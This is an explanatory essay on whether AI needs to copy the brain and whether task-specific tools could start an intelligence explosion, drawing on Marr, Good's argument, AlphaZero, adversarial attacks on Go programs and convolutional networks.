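# Whether artificial intelligence must imitate the human brain, and whether task-specific tools could cause an intelligence explosion

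## What it means to imitate a brain, and what an intelligence explosion would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing in which people build machines to do work that otherwise takes a human mind, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since the field began in the mid-twentieth century, researchers have argued over how closely such a machine must resemble the human brain. Some think engineers will have to copy the brain's structure, or at least the way it works. Others reply that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and that a machine may likewise achieve the brain's results in a different way.

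Another dispute concerns what happens once AI becomes good at building AI. An intelligence explosion would be a runaway process in which AI improves AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. In the classic accounts, a machine with very broad abilities starts the process. But much of the AI built so far consists of tools for particular jobs, which raises the question of whether such tools alone could start it.

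Whether AI must imitate the brain and whether task-specific tools could cause an intelligence explosion are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A cell-for-cell computer copy of a worm's nervous system would be about as brain-like as a machine can get, but it would never design a computer chip. A program that makes millions of random changes to computer code, and keeps those that make AI systems cheaper to train, need not resemble a brain at all. Yet if it also works on its own code, its improvements could help it find further ones, and this loop might lead to an intelligence explosion. That risk depends on what a machine can do and how its output is used, not on whether it works like a brain inside.

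### Three levels at which a machine can copy

Much of the disagreement about whether AI must imitate the brain comes from the vagueness of the phrase "imitate the brain". David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, offered a way to make it more precise. He held that understanding a system that processes information requires describing it at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. One of his examples was a supermarket cash register, which can be compared with a customer who checks the same bill by hand, with two items at 4.70 and 2.85.

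At the level of the problem, the register and the customer both add. Marr also asked why addition is the right operation here rather than multiplication, and found that the rules of shopping together define addition. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till, or on whether the customer sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. If the customer returns an item, the refund should cancel the price.

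The customer and the register may differ at the level of procedure. The customer adds the decimal digits on paper from the right: 0 and 5 make 5, then 7 and 8 make 15, which leaves 5 and carries 1, for a total of 7.55. A mechanical register with a wheel for each digit carries in much the same way, but an electronic one may store the prices as strings of zeros and ones and follow other steps. At the physical level they have nothing in common, since the customer uses nerve cells and a pencil and the register uses transistors or gears. The levels constrain one another only weakly. For example, W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a computer from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable procedure for noughts and crosses.

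A machine can therefore imitate the brain at one of Marr's levels and not at another. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, argue that most commentators neglect the "why" part of Marr's top level, which explains a system's computation by looking at its surroundings. Their example is the brain circuit that holds the eyes in position. It converts signals about eye velocity into signals about eye position, which amounts to mathematical integration, and it integrates because position is the integral of velocity. An engineer who needed to steer a camera from velocity signals would also end up computing an integral, even without having heard of the circuit. When a machine and a brain compute the same thing, then, the likeness may come from the problem they share, so it is weak evidence of copying.

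In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) dismissed as superstition the importance his contemporaries attached to the fact that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity. Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose computer was to be entirely mechanical, and chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in the nervous system. Turing advised people seeking similarities to look for "mathematical analogies of function" rather than physical ones.

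### What neural networks took from the brain

Artificial neural networks, on which most of today's leading AI systems run, began with a description of nerve cells. An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets how much that input counts), adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function to get its output. Engineers arrange these neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. To train the network, engineers give it an example and measure how far its answer is from the right one. In a network with many layers it is hard to tell which weights produced the error, so they use a method called backpropagation. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how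 much the error would rise or fall if each weight went up a little. The training program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process with more examples until the error stops falling.

Neural networks draw on the brain, but only a little. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the idea of the unit to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who in 1943 described the neuron as a switch that is either on or off. The idea of learning by changing connections owes something to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who pointed out in 1949 that pathways in the brain strengthen with use, and Frank Rosenblatt built it into a machine, the perceptron, in 1958. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues made influential with a 1986 paper, did not come directly from neuroscience, and researchers still dispute whether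 a brain could do anything equivalent. The units are also crude, and by Quanta Magazine's account it takes a network five to eight layers deep to match the complexity of one biological neuron. The single nerve cell that signals when a maggot's body has stretched too far has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. In Marr's terms, neural networks copy nothing from the brain at the physical level and borrow a rough plan of organisation at the level of procedure.

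It is harder to say whether the borrowing explains their success. Hurt, in *AI and the Human Brain*, reports the view that it is no coincidence that the most biologically inspired models have performed best. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* counters that many recent advances have moved away from neuroscience, and that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, is strikingly unlike a brain. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different comparisons. Any neural network looks biological next to a program with handwritten rules, and neural networks have outperformed such programs. Among neural networks, however, the transformer shows that a less brain-like design can perform best. Ancestry in neuroscience is also limited evidence that a system imitates a brain. The Transmitter recounts that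 John von Neumann's 1945 outline of the modern digital computer had just one citation, to a founding paper of computational neuroscience, yet people don't regard desktop computers as copies of the brain.

### The aeroplane argument

The standard reply to people who think AI must copy the brain is a comparison with flight. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their AI textbook that people achieved artificial flight when they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They add that aeronautical engineers don't define the goal of their field as building a machine that a pigeon would mistake for another pigeon.

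The argument that AI need not imitate the brain compares intelligence to flight. Anything that stays up and gets somewhere is flying, however it does it. A bird is one solution, shaped by muscle, bone and feather. The laws of lift and drag hold for any wing, so an engineer who knows them can ignore the bird and may well beat it, because metal and fuel allow things that muscle does not. The brain is likewise one solution to intelligence. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) lists the limits that shaped it: slow neurons, a tight energy supply and little memory. An engineer free of those limits has no obvious reason to reproduce their effects.

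Several researchers made the same case in interviews with Business Insider in 2015. Peter Stone, of the University of Texas, said that aeroplanes and birds both fly, but in very different ways. Norvig, then director of research at Google, went further, arguing that copying the brain can be the stupid choice. Someone who has to multiply two ten-digit numbers, he argued, does better to reason like a computer, or to use one, than to rely on an unaided brain. Bart Selman, of Cornell, said that nobody quite knew how the brain recognised speech, and that its method was probably more complicated than the one machines were using.

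In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine, answering typed questions, tries to pass for a human being. Typing kept irrelevant failings out of the test, since a machine should not be marked down for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Turing himself objected that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine played the game well. The test can therefore err only by failing a machine that thinks, perhaps in an alien way, so failure does not prove that a machine cannot think.

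The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in a passage that a blog reprinted as *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022), grants that a machine of human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a person. But he also writes, of aircraft, that "a little more bird would not be all bad." Birds influenced the Wright brothers in several ways, and the study of flying animals still informs aircraft design. Brooks credits it with the winglets on the wing tips of jets. Aeroplanes go faster and further than birds, but a person still cannot rise from the ground and perch in a tall tree, or take off and land at will without a large and very noisy machine.

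The perching example shows that whether engineers have matched birds depends on the task. Aircraft far outperform birds at carrying passengers across an ocean, but engineers can still learn from how birds land on a branch. Claims that AI has matched the brain "by other means" likewise need to specify the task.

The aeroplane shows that some things nature does can also be done in other ways, so copying nature is not a logical necessity. It does not show that anyone knows another route to intelligence. The Wright brothers' successors had aerodynamics, a theory of flight that applied to birds and machines alike, and Russell and Norvig themselves credit that theory. Whether anything comparable exists for intelligence is open to argument. Banerjee doubts that the parallel holds, because physical laws govern flight and people understand them, while intelligence is tied to goals, values and context.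 But people sometimes build things that work before they can explain them, so a missing theory would not rule out another route, and evidence on whether one exists has to come from the machines themselves.

### What researchers are trying to build

Researchers disagree about copying partly because they have different aims. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, wanted to explain the human mind. They held that people and machines both think by manipulating symbols according to rules, so a program could serve as a theory of how a person solves a problem. A program that got the right answer through steps people don't use would fail as such a theory. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". By his definition, a program doesn't have to follow human steps as long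 as it reaches the goal.

In *AI versus the human brain*, James V. Stone (2024) distinguishes similarly between scientists, who want a system that can tackle a wide range of tasks and think like a human, and technologists, who only want to solve a hard problem. The scientists' goal, as he describes it, combines generality with human-like thinking, but these are separate. A system could handle a wide range of tasks without thinking like a human, and a model of human memory could be accurate in every detail but useless for anything else.

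In 2018 the statistician Michael Jordan, of the University of California, Berkeley, complained that public discussion focused on one of the aims and neglected the others. He called that aim, building a machine with the abilities of a person, "human-imitative AI". He contrasted it with systems that assist people, such as a search engine, which extends a person's memory, and with large networks of data and devices that could run a transport or health system more safely. He argued that success at human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the problems those systems raise. Because "imitative" here refers to abilities, a machine could be human-imitative in Jordan's sense, matching people at Marr's top level, even if its internal workings were not based on the brain.

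### Tools, general-purpose systems and agents

People also use terms loosely when they debate an intelligence explosion. A *task-specific tool*, which many writers call narrow AI, is a system built for one limited job, such as predicting the structure of proteins. A *general-purpose system* can do many unrelated intellectual tasks, including ones it was not built for. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal, instead of only returning an answer.

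These terms describe different things rather than levels on one scale: the makers' purpose, the range of what the system can do, and whether it acts. A self-driving car acts all the time but can only drive. A system that only answers questions on law, cookery and physics has a wide range but is not an agent. A system may also turn out to do well at jobs its makers never had in mind. How safe a system is if it answers but does not act is a separate dispute.

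Even a system's range is hard to measure on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against the common picture in which AI progresses from narrow to human-level to superhuman. They define a system as having general intelligence to the degree that it can use information to reach many different goals in many kinds of environment. Reducing that to one number requires listing the goals and environments and deciding how much each counts, and there is no neutral way to do this. The same system could get very different scores under equally plausible scoring models. Humans look general partly because they choose the tests. No human can sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi mentally. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure, so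 the words "narrow" and "general" are still useful at the extremes.

Their objection also applies to the idea of an intelligence explosion, because intelligence cannot grow exponentially if it is not a single quantity. This does not rule out a runaway, but anyone who predicts one should name a measurable quantity, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

### Good's argument

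The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing's. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave it in a few sentences, which come apart into these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
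3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the ultraintelligent machine, that includes machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was not pessimistic about the prospect, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

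The steps depend on some unstated conditions. Somebody has to build the first machine, and the machines it *could* design have to actually be designed and built. Each round of improvement also can't be so much harder than the last that the process slows to a stop. Later writers have tried to quantify this last condition.

Good came close to saying that AI must imitate the brain. He believed that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design an ultraintelligent machine, and he spent much of the paper modifying a theory of Hebb's about how groups of neurons store memory and meaning. A few years earlier, he had imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater cost, one to match a baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it for a better design. But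 the four steps of his argument don't depend on imitating a brain, so the argument is equally sound or unsound for a machine that isn't modelled on one.

A task-specific tool fails at step 1. A pocket calculator far surpasses everyone at arithmetic, but it does only arithmetic, and designing calculators is not part of arithmetic. Its existence therefore gives no reason to expect an intelligence explosion, even if it gets better at arithmetic.

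Good's argument does not rule out an explosion caused by tools. He described a machine that would be sufficient to start one, but he did not show that such a machine is necessary. Step 1 also assumes far more ability than the later steps use. The machine has to surpass people at *all* intellectual work only so that the design of machines is certain to be included. The argument would work equally well for a system that was very bad at poetry and law but better than any engineer at designing AI. It might also work for a set of tools that each did part of the design work, with people doing the rest. In 1950, fifteen years before Good's paper, Turing had already suggested a more modest version, in which a machine might help to write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. He counted these among the "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

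## Chess and Go programs

For much of the twentieth century, chess was the standard example of a task that seemed to need human thought. Charles Babbage, Turing and John von Neumann all worked on how a machine might play it. Programs now beat every human player at chess and at Go, an East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory. Some of these programs reached that level by playing against themselves, making them early working examples of machines that improve themselves.

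### Looking ahead

A traditional chess program chooses a move using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program has three possible moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the program scores the resulting positions in pawns, so that +3 means an advantage worth three pawns.

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Worst case |
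|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +9 | +8 | +1 |
| C | +4 | +6 | +7 | +4 |

Move B could lead to the highest scores, but a competent opponent will choose the first reply, which leaves the program only one pawn up. The program therefore plays C, which guarantees at least +4. A real program does the same thing many moves deep, taking the best score for itself on its own turns and the worst on the opponent's.

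The number of positions multiplies with each extra move, so programs skip those that cannot affect the choice. After the program scores every reply to A, it has a worst case of +3 for that move. The first reply to B scores +1, so the program can drop B without scoring the other two replies, which cannot raise B's worst case. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, leaves seven positions to score instead of nine. If the program had started with C, it could have dropped both A and B after one reply each and scored only five. Good programs therefore put a lot of effort into guessing which move to examine first.

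IBM's Deep Blue used this kind of search when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in 1997. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) put the machine's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. At those rates, the machine would examine 36 billion positions in three minutes and Kasparov would examine 360.

Deep Blue relied on human knowledge of chess as well as speed. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the parts of a typical strong program in the same tradition, and most of them contain such knowledge. Experts chose the features used to score a position, such as pawn structure and king safety. The program also had a library of openings and tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces.

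This approach did not work for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the failure to the game's subtlety, which kept scientists from finding good rules of thumb, so programs had to learn from games instead. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo this way. Its engineers first trained a neural network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

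### How AlphaZero learned

In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games altogether. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and had only the rules to go on. AlphaZero followed within months and applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its training repeats four steps:

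1. A neural network takes in a position and returns two things: a probability for each legal move, and an estimate *v* of the final result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Say it gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.
2. A tree search tests these proposals by playing out 800 short lines from the position. At each point it favours moves that have scored well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. If B turns out better than the network's first guess, the search returns to it more often, perhaps 560 times, against 160 for A and 80 for C. These counts become improved probabilities of 20 per cent for A, 70 for B and 10 for C.
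3. The program picks its move from the improved probabilities, does the same for the other side, and plays on to the end. The rules then give the true result *z*: a win, a draw or a loss.
4. The training program adjusts the network's weights so that its next guesses come closer to the search's probabilities and to the true result. The new network then returns to the first step.

The quantity that the fourth step reduces is

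$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. In the second, **p** is the network's move probabilities and **π** is those from the search. In the example, this term starts at 1.14 and falls to 0.80 if the network learns to match the search exactly. The last term penalises very large weights *θ*, which helps stop the network from memorising particular games.

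The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it. Elo ratings are based on players' results against one another, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Each round of training gives the network some of the search's advantage, so the next search starts from better guesses.

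AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself over nine hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It then beat Stockfish, a traditional world-champion program, in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported 155 wins and six losses in a fuller evaluation of 1,000 games. AlphaZero also won 91.2 per cent of its games against the leading shogi program and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

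Stockfish, today's strongest chess engine, combines the two traditions. It still searches with alpha-beta pruning, but a small neural network now scores the positions. The release notes for Stockfish 18 describe training such networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2026 for the twelfth season in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Its developers have since released Stockfish 19, which they rate up to 44 Elo points higher than version 18.

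### What came from the brain

People and programs are more alike at the level of the problem than at Marr's other two levels, because the rules give both the same aim. This is presumably why AlphaZero arrived at each of the twelve most common human chess openings without having seen a human game.

The likeness is weaker at the level of procedure. People and programs both look ahead, and Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach" because it concentrates on promising lines. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, far fewer than Stockfish's roughly 60 million but still 30,000 times Kasparov's rate. People also learn games by trial and error, but someone who played ten games of chess a day would need 12,000 years to play the 44 million that AlphaZero played in training. At the physical level, the programs copied nothing from the brain.

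DeepMind also tested whether imitating human players, as distinct from human brains, helps a program play Go. It trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training. The network trained on expert moves was still better at predicting what a professional would play, even though it was now the weaker player.

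### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, as AlphaZero does), drew a general rule from cases like these. He argued that methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, he reasoned, so the advantage of such methods grows over time. Building in knowledge by hand helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and breakthroughs come from scaling up search and learning instead.

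Sutton's first example was chess. When Deep Blue won, many researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game complained that brute force was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and Sutton found the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run."

Sutton criticizes a particular kind of imitation, in which researchers build their own idea of how they think into a program. Such ideas may be wrong about the brain, so we can infer little from their failure about a machine that copied what brains really do. Sutton himself wanted machines that can discover things as people do, without containing what people have already discovered.

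One serious reply to Sutton is that human knowledge can help a program achieve more with the same amount of computation. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, but its developer gave it extra help. One of its inputs marks stones that the opponent could capture in a "ladder", a long zigzag chase across the board. AlphaGo Zero grasped ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early. KataGo also learns to predict things beyond the winner, such as who will own each point on the board. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), KataGo's various changes made it several orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier work.

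Some of those changes are general training improvements that are not specific to Go, so the figure does not measure the value of Go knowledge alone. Sutton could also reply that he had already granted the short-term benefit. But someone with a fixed budget has to build the program in the short term, and a saving of that size can decide whether the project is possible. KataGo's results make it hard to argue that human knowledge is useless, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that programs should learn mostly through self-play.

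### Self-improvement that stays inside the game

A program that learns by self-play improves itself. The network from one round plays the games that train the next, and nobody supplies examples or corrects its moves. AlphaZero learned this way without starting an intelligence explosion, so an explosion must require more than this kind of loop.

The published ratings show that the gains shrank as training continued. In chess, AlphaZero went from random play to Stockfish's level in the first 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. After the other 400,000, it scored 64 per cent against Stockfish in their 100-game match, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points. In Go, a first version of AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours of training to pass the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, which was rated 3,739. A second version, with a larger network, reached 5,185 after forty days. That is about 1,450 points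 higher after over 25 times as much training time, although the comparison is rough because the networks differed.

Chess ratings flatten partly because of the game itself. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so near the top, where programs make few mistakes to exploit, ratings bunch together. The training loop is also limited because it changes only the network's weights. The network's layout, the search procedure, the training formula and the chips stay as the engineers chose them.

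Changes to those fixed parts can make a program much stronger. When Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero's network with the older AlphaGo design on the same set of games, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points. Merging the older design's two separate networks into one added about 600 more. People made both changes, and they were also responsible for most of the later progress in chess engines. The developers of Stockfish estimated in the notes for version 14 that they had gained about 80 Elo points a year over five years.

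A strong Go program is no better than a weak one at designing neural networks, so self-play doesn't improve the parts of the system that limit it, such as the network's design. In this way it differs from the process Good described and from AlphaEvolve, a later program whose output sped up the training of the model it ran on. DeepMind's researchers, rather than the program itself, extended AlphaZero's method from Go to chess and shogi, and they trained a new network from scratch for each game.

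The method also depends on conditions that games meet unusually well. AlphaZero was given the exact rules, so it could simulate millions of games cheaply and determine who had won each one. Someone trying to improve AI in general has no such rules for predicting how a new network design will perform. They usually have to build the design, pay to test it, and then decide which measure of success to trust.

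### Losing to a strategy that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues tested whether a program that plays Go better than any person also understands everything an ordinary player understands. They trained a second program solely to beat one such program, KataGo. The second program played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network but not see its weights. Trained with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97 per cent of games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

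Amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go, but it beat KataGo by exploiting a blind spot. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. The attacker still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

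The contest was arguably lopsided, since the attacker could practise endlessly against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. A human champion would soon have noticed the trick. From December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions that showed the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker.

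Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the repair did not last. They trained a new attacker, which used a larger ring and won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's strengthened network of May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply. They also ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker then beat the final defender in 81 per cent of games at a moderate search depth, using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, and ring attacks beat that too.

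Human players see these rings as small variations on one idea, and a novice can defend against all of them once the idea is explained. The programs learned to handle the versions they had trained on but failed against new ones. Since the type of network has been ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never encounter positions that expose a mistake they all share. Whatever the cause, KataGo evidently evaluates the safety of stones by something other than the simple concept that people use, and its strength in ordinary games had hidden the difference.

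Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, warned against a related mistake in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), a viewpoint in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He argued that people judge a Go program as they would a Go champion. A person who plays at that level is probably clever in other ways, so they assume that the machine is too. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and a person had to move its pieces. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, Bundy rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence.

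He was right about what success at Go proves. He also predicted that AI would remain a collection of specialised machines, each brilliant in its own area and very stupid outside it. The general-purpose language models that followed fit that prediction much less well.

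## Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex

The neural networks inside AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are convolutional networks, a type that engineers first developed to recognise images. Their design came from studies of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see. Few successful AI designs draw as heavily on a specific finding about the brain. But engineers used only part of what neuroscientists had found, and they trained the networks by a method that the brain may be unable to use.

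### From cats' neurons to AlexNet

Starting in the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single neurons in the visual cortex of cats while showing them spots and bars of light. Each neuron responded to only a small part of the scene, called its receptive field. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, fired most for a bar or edge at one angle in one place. Complex cells also responded most to one angle, but they kept firing when the bar moved a little.

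Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each kind of cell builds on a simpler kind. Some cells respond best to a bright spot with a dark ring around it, and others to the reverse. *Network Deconvolution* (2019) describes these as the basis of the simple cells. If a row of them feeds one neuron, that neuron will respond to a bar along the row. If several such neurons prefer the same angle but slightly different positions, and they feed another neuron, that last neuron will respond to the bar in any of those positions.

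In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this scheme into a neural network, the neocognitron. It alternated two kinds of layer. Units in the first kind detected a pattern in one place, and units in the second responded if any of several neighbouring detectors did. After a few pairs of layers, a unit could respond to a whole handwritten character, even if it was shifted or slightly distorted. The network learned without being given the right answers, by strengthening the connections of whichever units responded most.

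In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept the layered plan but used backpropagation to train their network on handwritten digits from US zip codes. xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) counts both the neocognitron and LeCun's LeNet among brain-inspired designs.

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a much larger network on the same plan, with about 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each picture belonged to. AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and many computer vision researchers soon switched to convolutional networks. AlexNet was a task-specific tool that could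 only label photographs, and its labels were no help in designing a better network.

The network design based on the visual cortex was already decades old by 2012. It was mainly the resources that had changed: researchers now had more labelled photographs, and graphics processors fast enough to train networks on them. This fits Sutton's view that computation decides such contests, but Sutton acknowledged that the winning networks had kept the idea of convolution.

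### What a convolution does

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. A unit connected to all of them needs 150,528 weights. A unit in a convolutional network is connected only to a small window of the image. A window three pixels wide and three high covers nine pixels with three values each, so the unit needs only 27 weights. The network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image.

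A 3×3 filter that detects vertical edges in a greyscale image, where each pixel has one brightness value, might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. Over a patch with a brightness of 10 in the left and middle columns and 90 in the right, the weighted sum is 3 × (90 − 10) = 240. Over an evenly grey patch, it is 0. Sliding the filter across the whole image produces a map of its vertical edges.

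The savings are large. Suppose an engineer wants one unit for each of the 50,176 pixels in the colour image, all looking for the same feature:

| Arrangement | Weights per unit | Different weights in total |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | 150,528 | about 7.55 billion |
| Every unit sees a 3 by 3 window and has its own weights | 27 | about 1.35 million |
| Every unit sees a 3 by 3 window and all use one filter | 27 | 27 |

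Small receptive fields, which Hubel and Wiesel found in the cortex, cut the number of weights from 7.55 billion to 1.35 million. Sharing one filter across all positions cuts it to 27, but this step has no exact equivalent in the brain. Each neuron has its own connections, and neurons in different places have no known way of keeping theirs identical. xcorr calls weight sharing a crude approximation of how the cortex is laid out. Engineers have a good reason to use it regardless of how the brain works, because an edge looks the same anywhere in a photograph, so a detector that works in one place should work everywhere.

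Many networks then keep only the largest value in each two-by-two block of the map. This step, called pooling, makes them less sensitive to small shifts, much like complex cells.

Nobody copied the filters themselves from the cortex. AlexNet started with random weights, and after training its first layer contained edge detectors at many angles, rather like simple cells. The method in *Network Deconvolution*, which removes the overlap in information between neighbouring pixels, produced filters that closely resembled the spot-and-ring pattern of real cells. As with Bechtel and Shagrir's eye-position circuit, the likeness may come from the problem, since brains and networks must both process the same kind of images.

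### What engineers left out

Information about objects passes through a series of areas in the cortex, from V1, where many of the edge-detecting cells are, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). To compare these areas with a network, researchers show both the same pictures. They use some of the pictures to fit a formula that predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's unit values, then test it on the rest. The better the predictions, the higher the network's *brain alignment*.

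In 2014, Daniel Yamins and his colleagues compared the visual cortex with thousands of convolutional networks that they had trained to categorise objects. According to *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), the middle layers predicted area V4 best, and later layers matched area IT. The order of the layers therefore roughly followed the order of the brain areas, although the networks had learned from pictures, not brain recordings.

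A standard convolutional network passes information in one direction, from the image to the answer. In discussing the limits of such models, *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* points out that the cortex also has dense connections running back from later areas to earlier ones. This difference may matter more as time passes after a picture appears. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) describes recordings from 131 sites in IT while two monkeys watched 300-millisecond videos. One-way networks explained a significant part of the early responses, at about 90 to 180 milliseconds, but did much worse at 480 to 570. Networks with simple internal loops did no better, but networks trained on video predicted the late responses of some neurons better than the one-way networks.

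### Could a brain use backpropagation?

The biggest omission may be how the brain learns. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B through a connection of strength 0.8, and B's output is too high by 0.5. If we ignore how steeply B responds to its input, backpropagation multiplies the two numbers and assigns A an error of 0.4. A computer can do this because it has the 0.8 in memory. In a brain, the connection carries signals only from A to B. The error would have to return through a separate connection, which would also need a strength of 0.8 and have to change whenever the first one did.

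Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem, because something would have to carry a copy of each forward weight to the backward path. *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* (Khan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes evidence from recordings that feedback connections in the cortex are asymmetric.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes for backpropagation. *Feedback alignment* sends errors back through fixed random connections. During training, the forward weights move towards agreement with the random ones, so the corrections become roughly right. In *predictive coding*, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and receives back only the errors in its prediction, so a connection can adjust using signals available at its own two ends. The classic versions still assume matching connections in both directions. *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity*,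 which biologists have observed in real neurons, strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. By itself, this rule doesn't use information about whether the animal's final answer was right.

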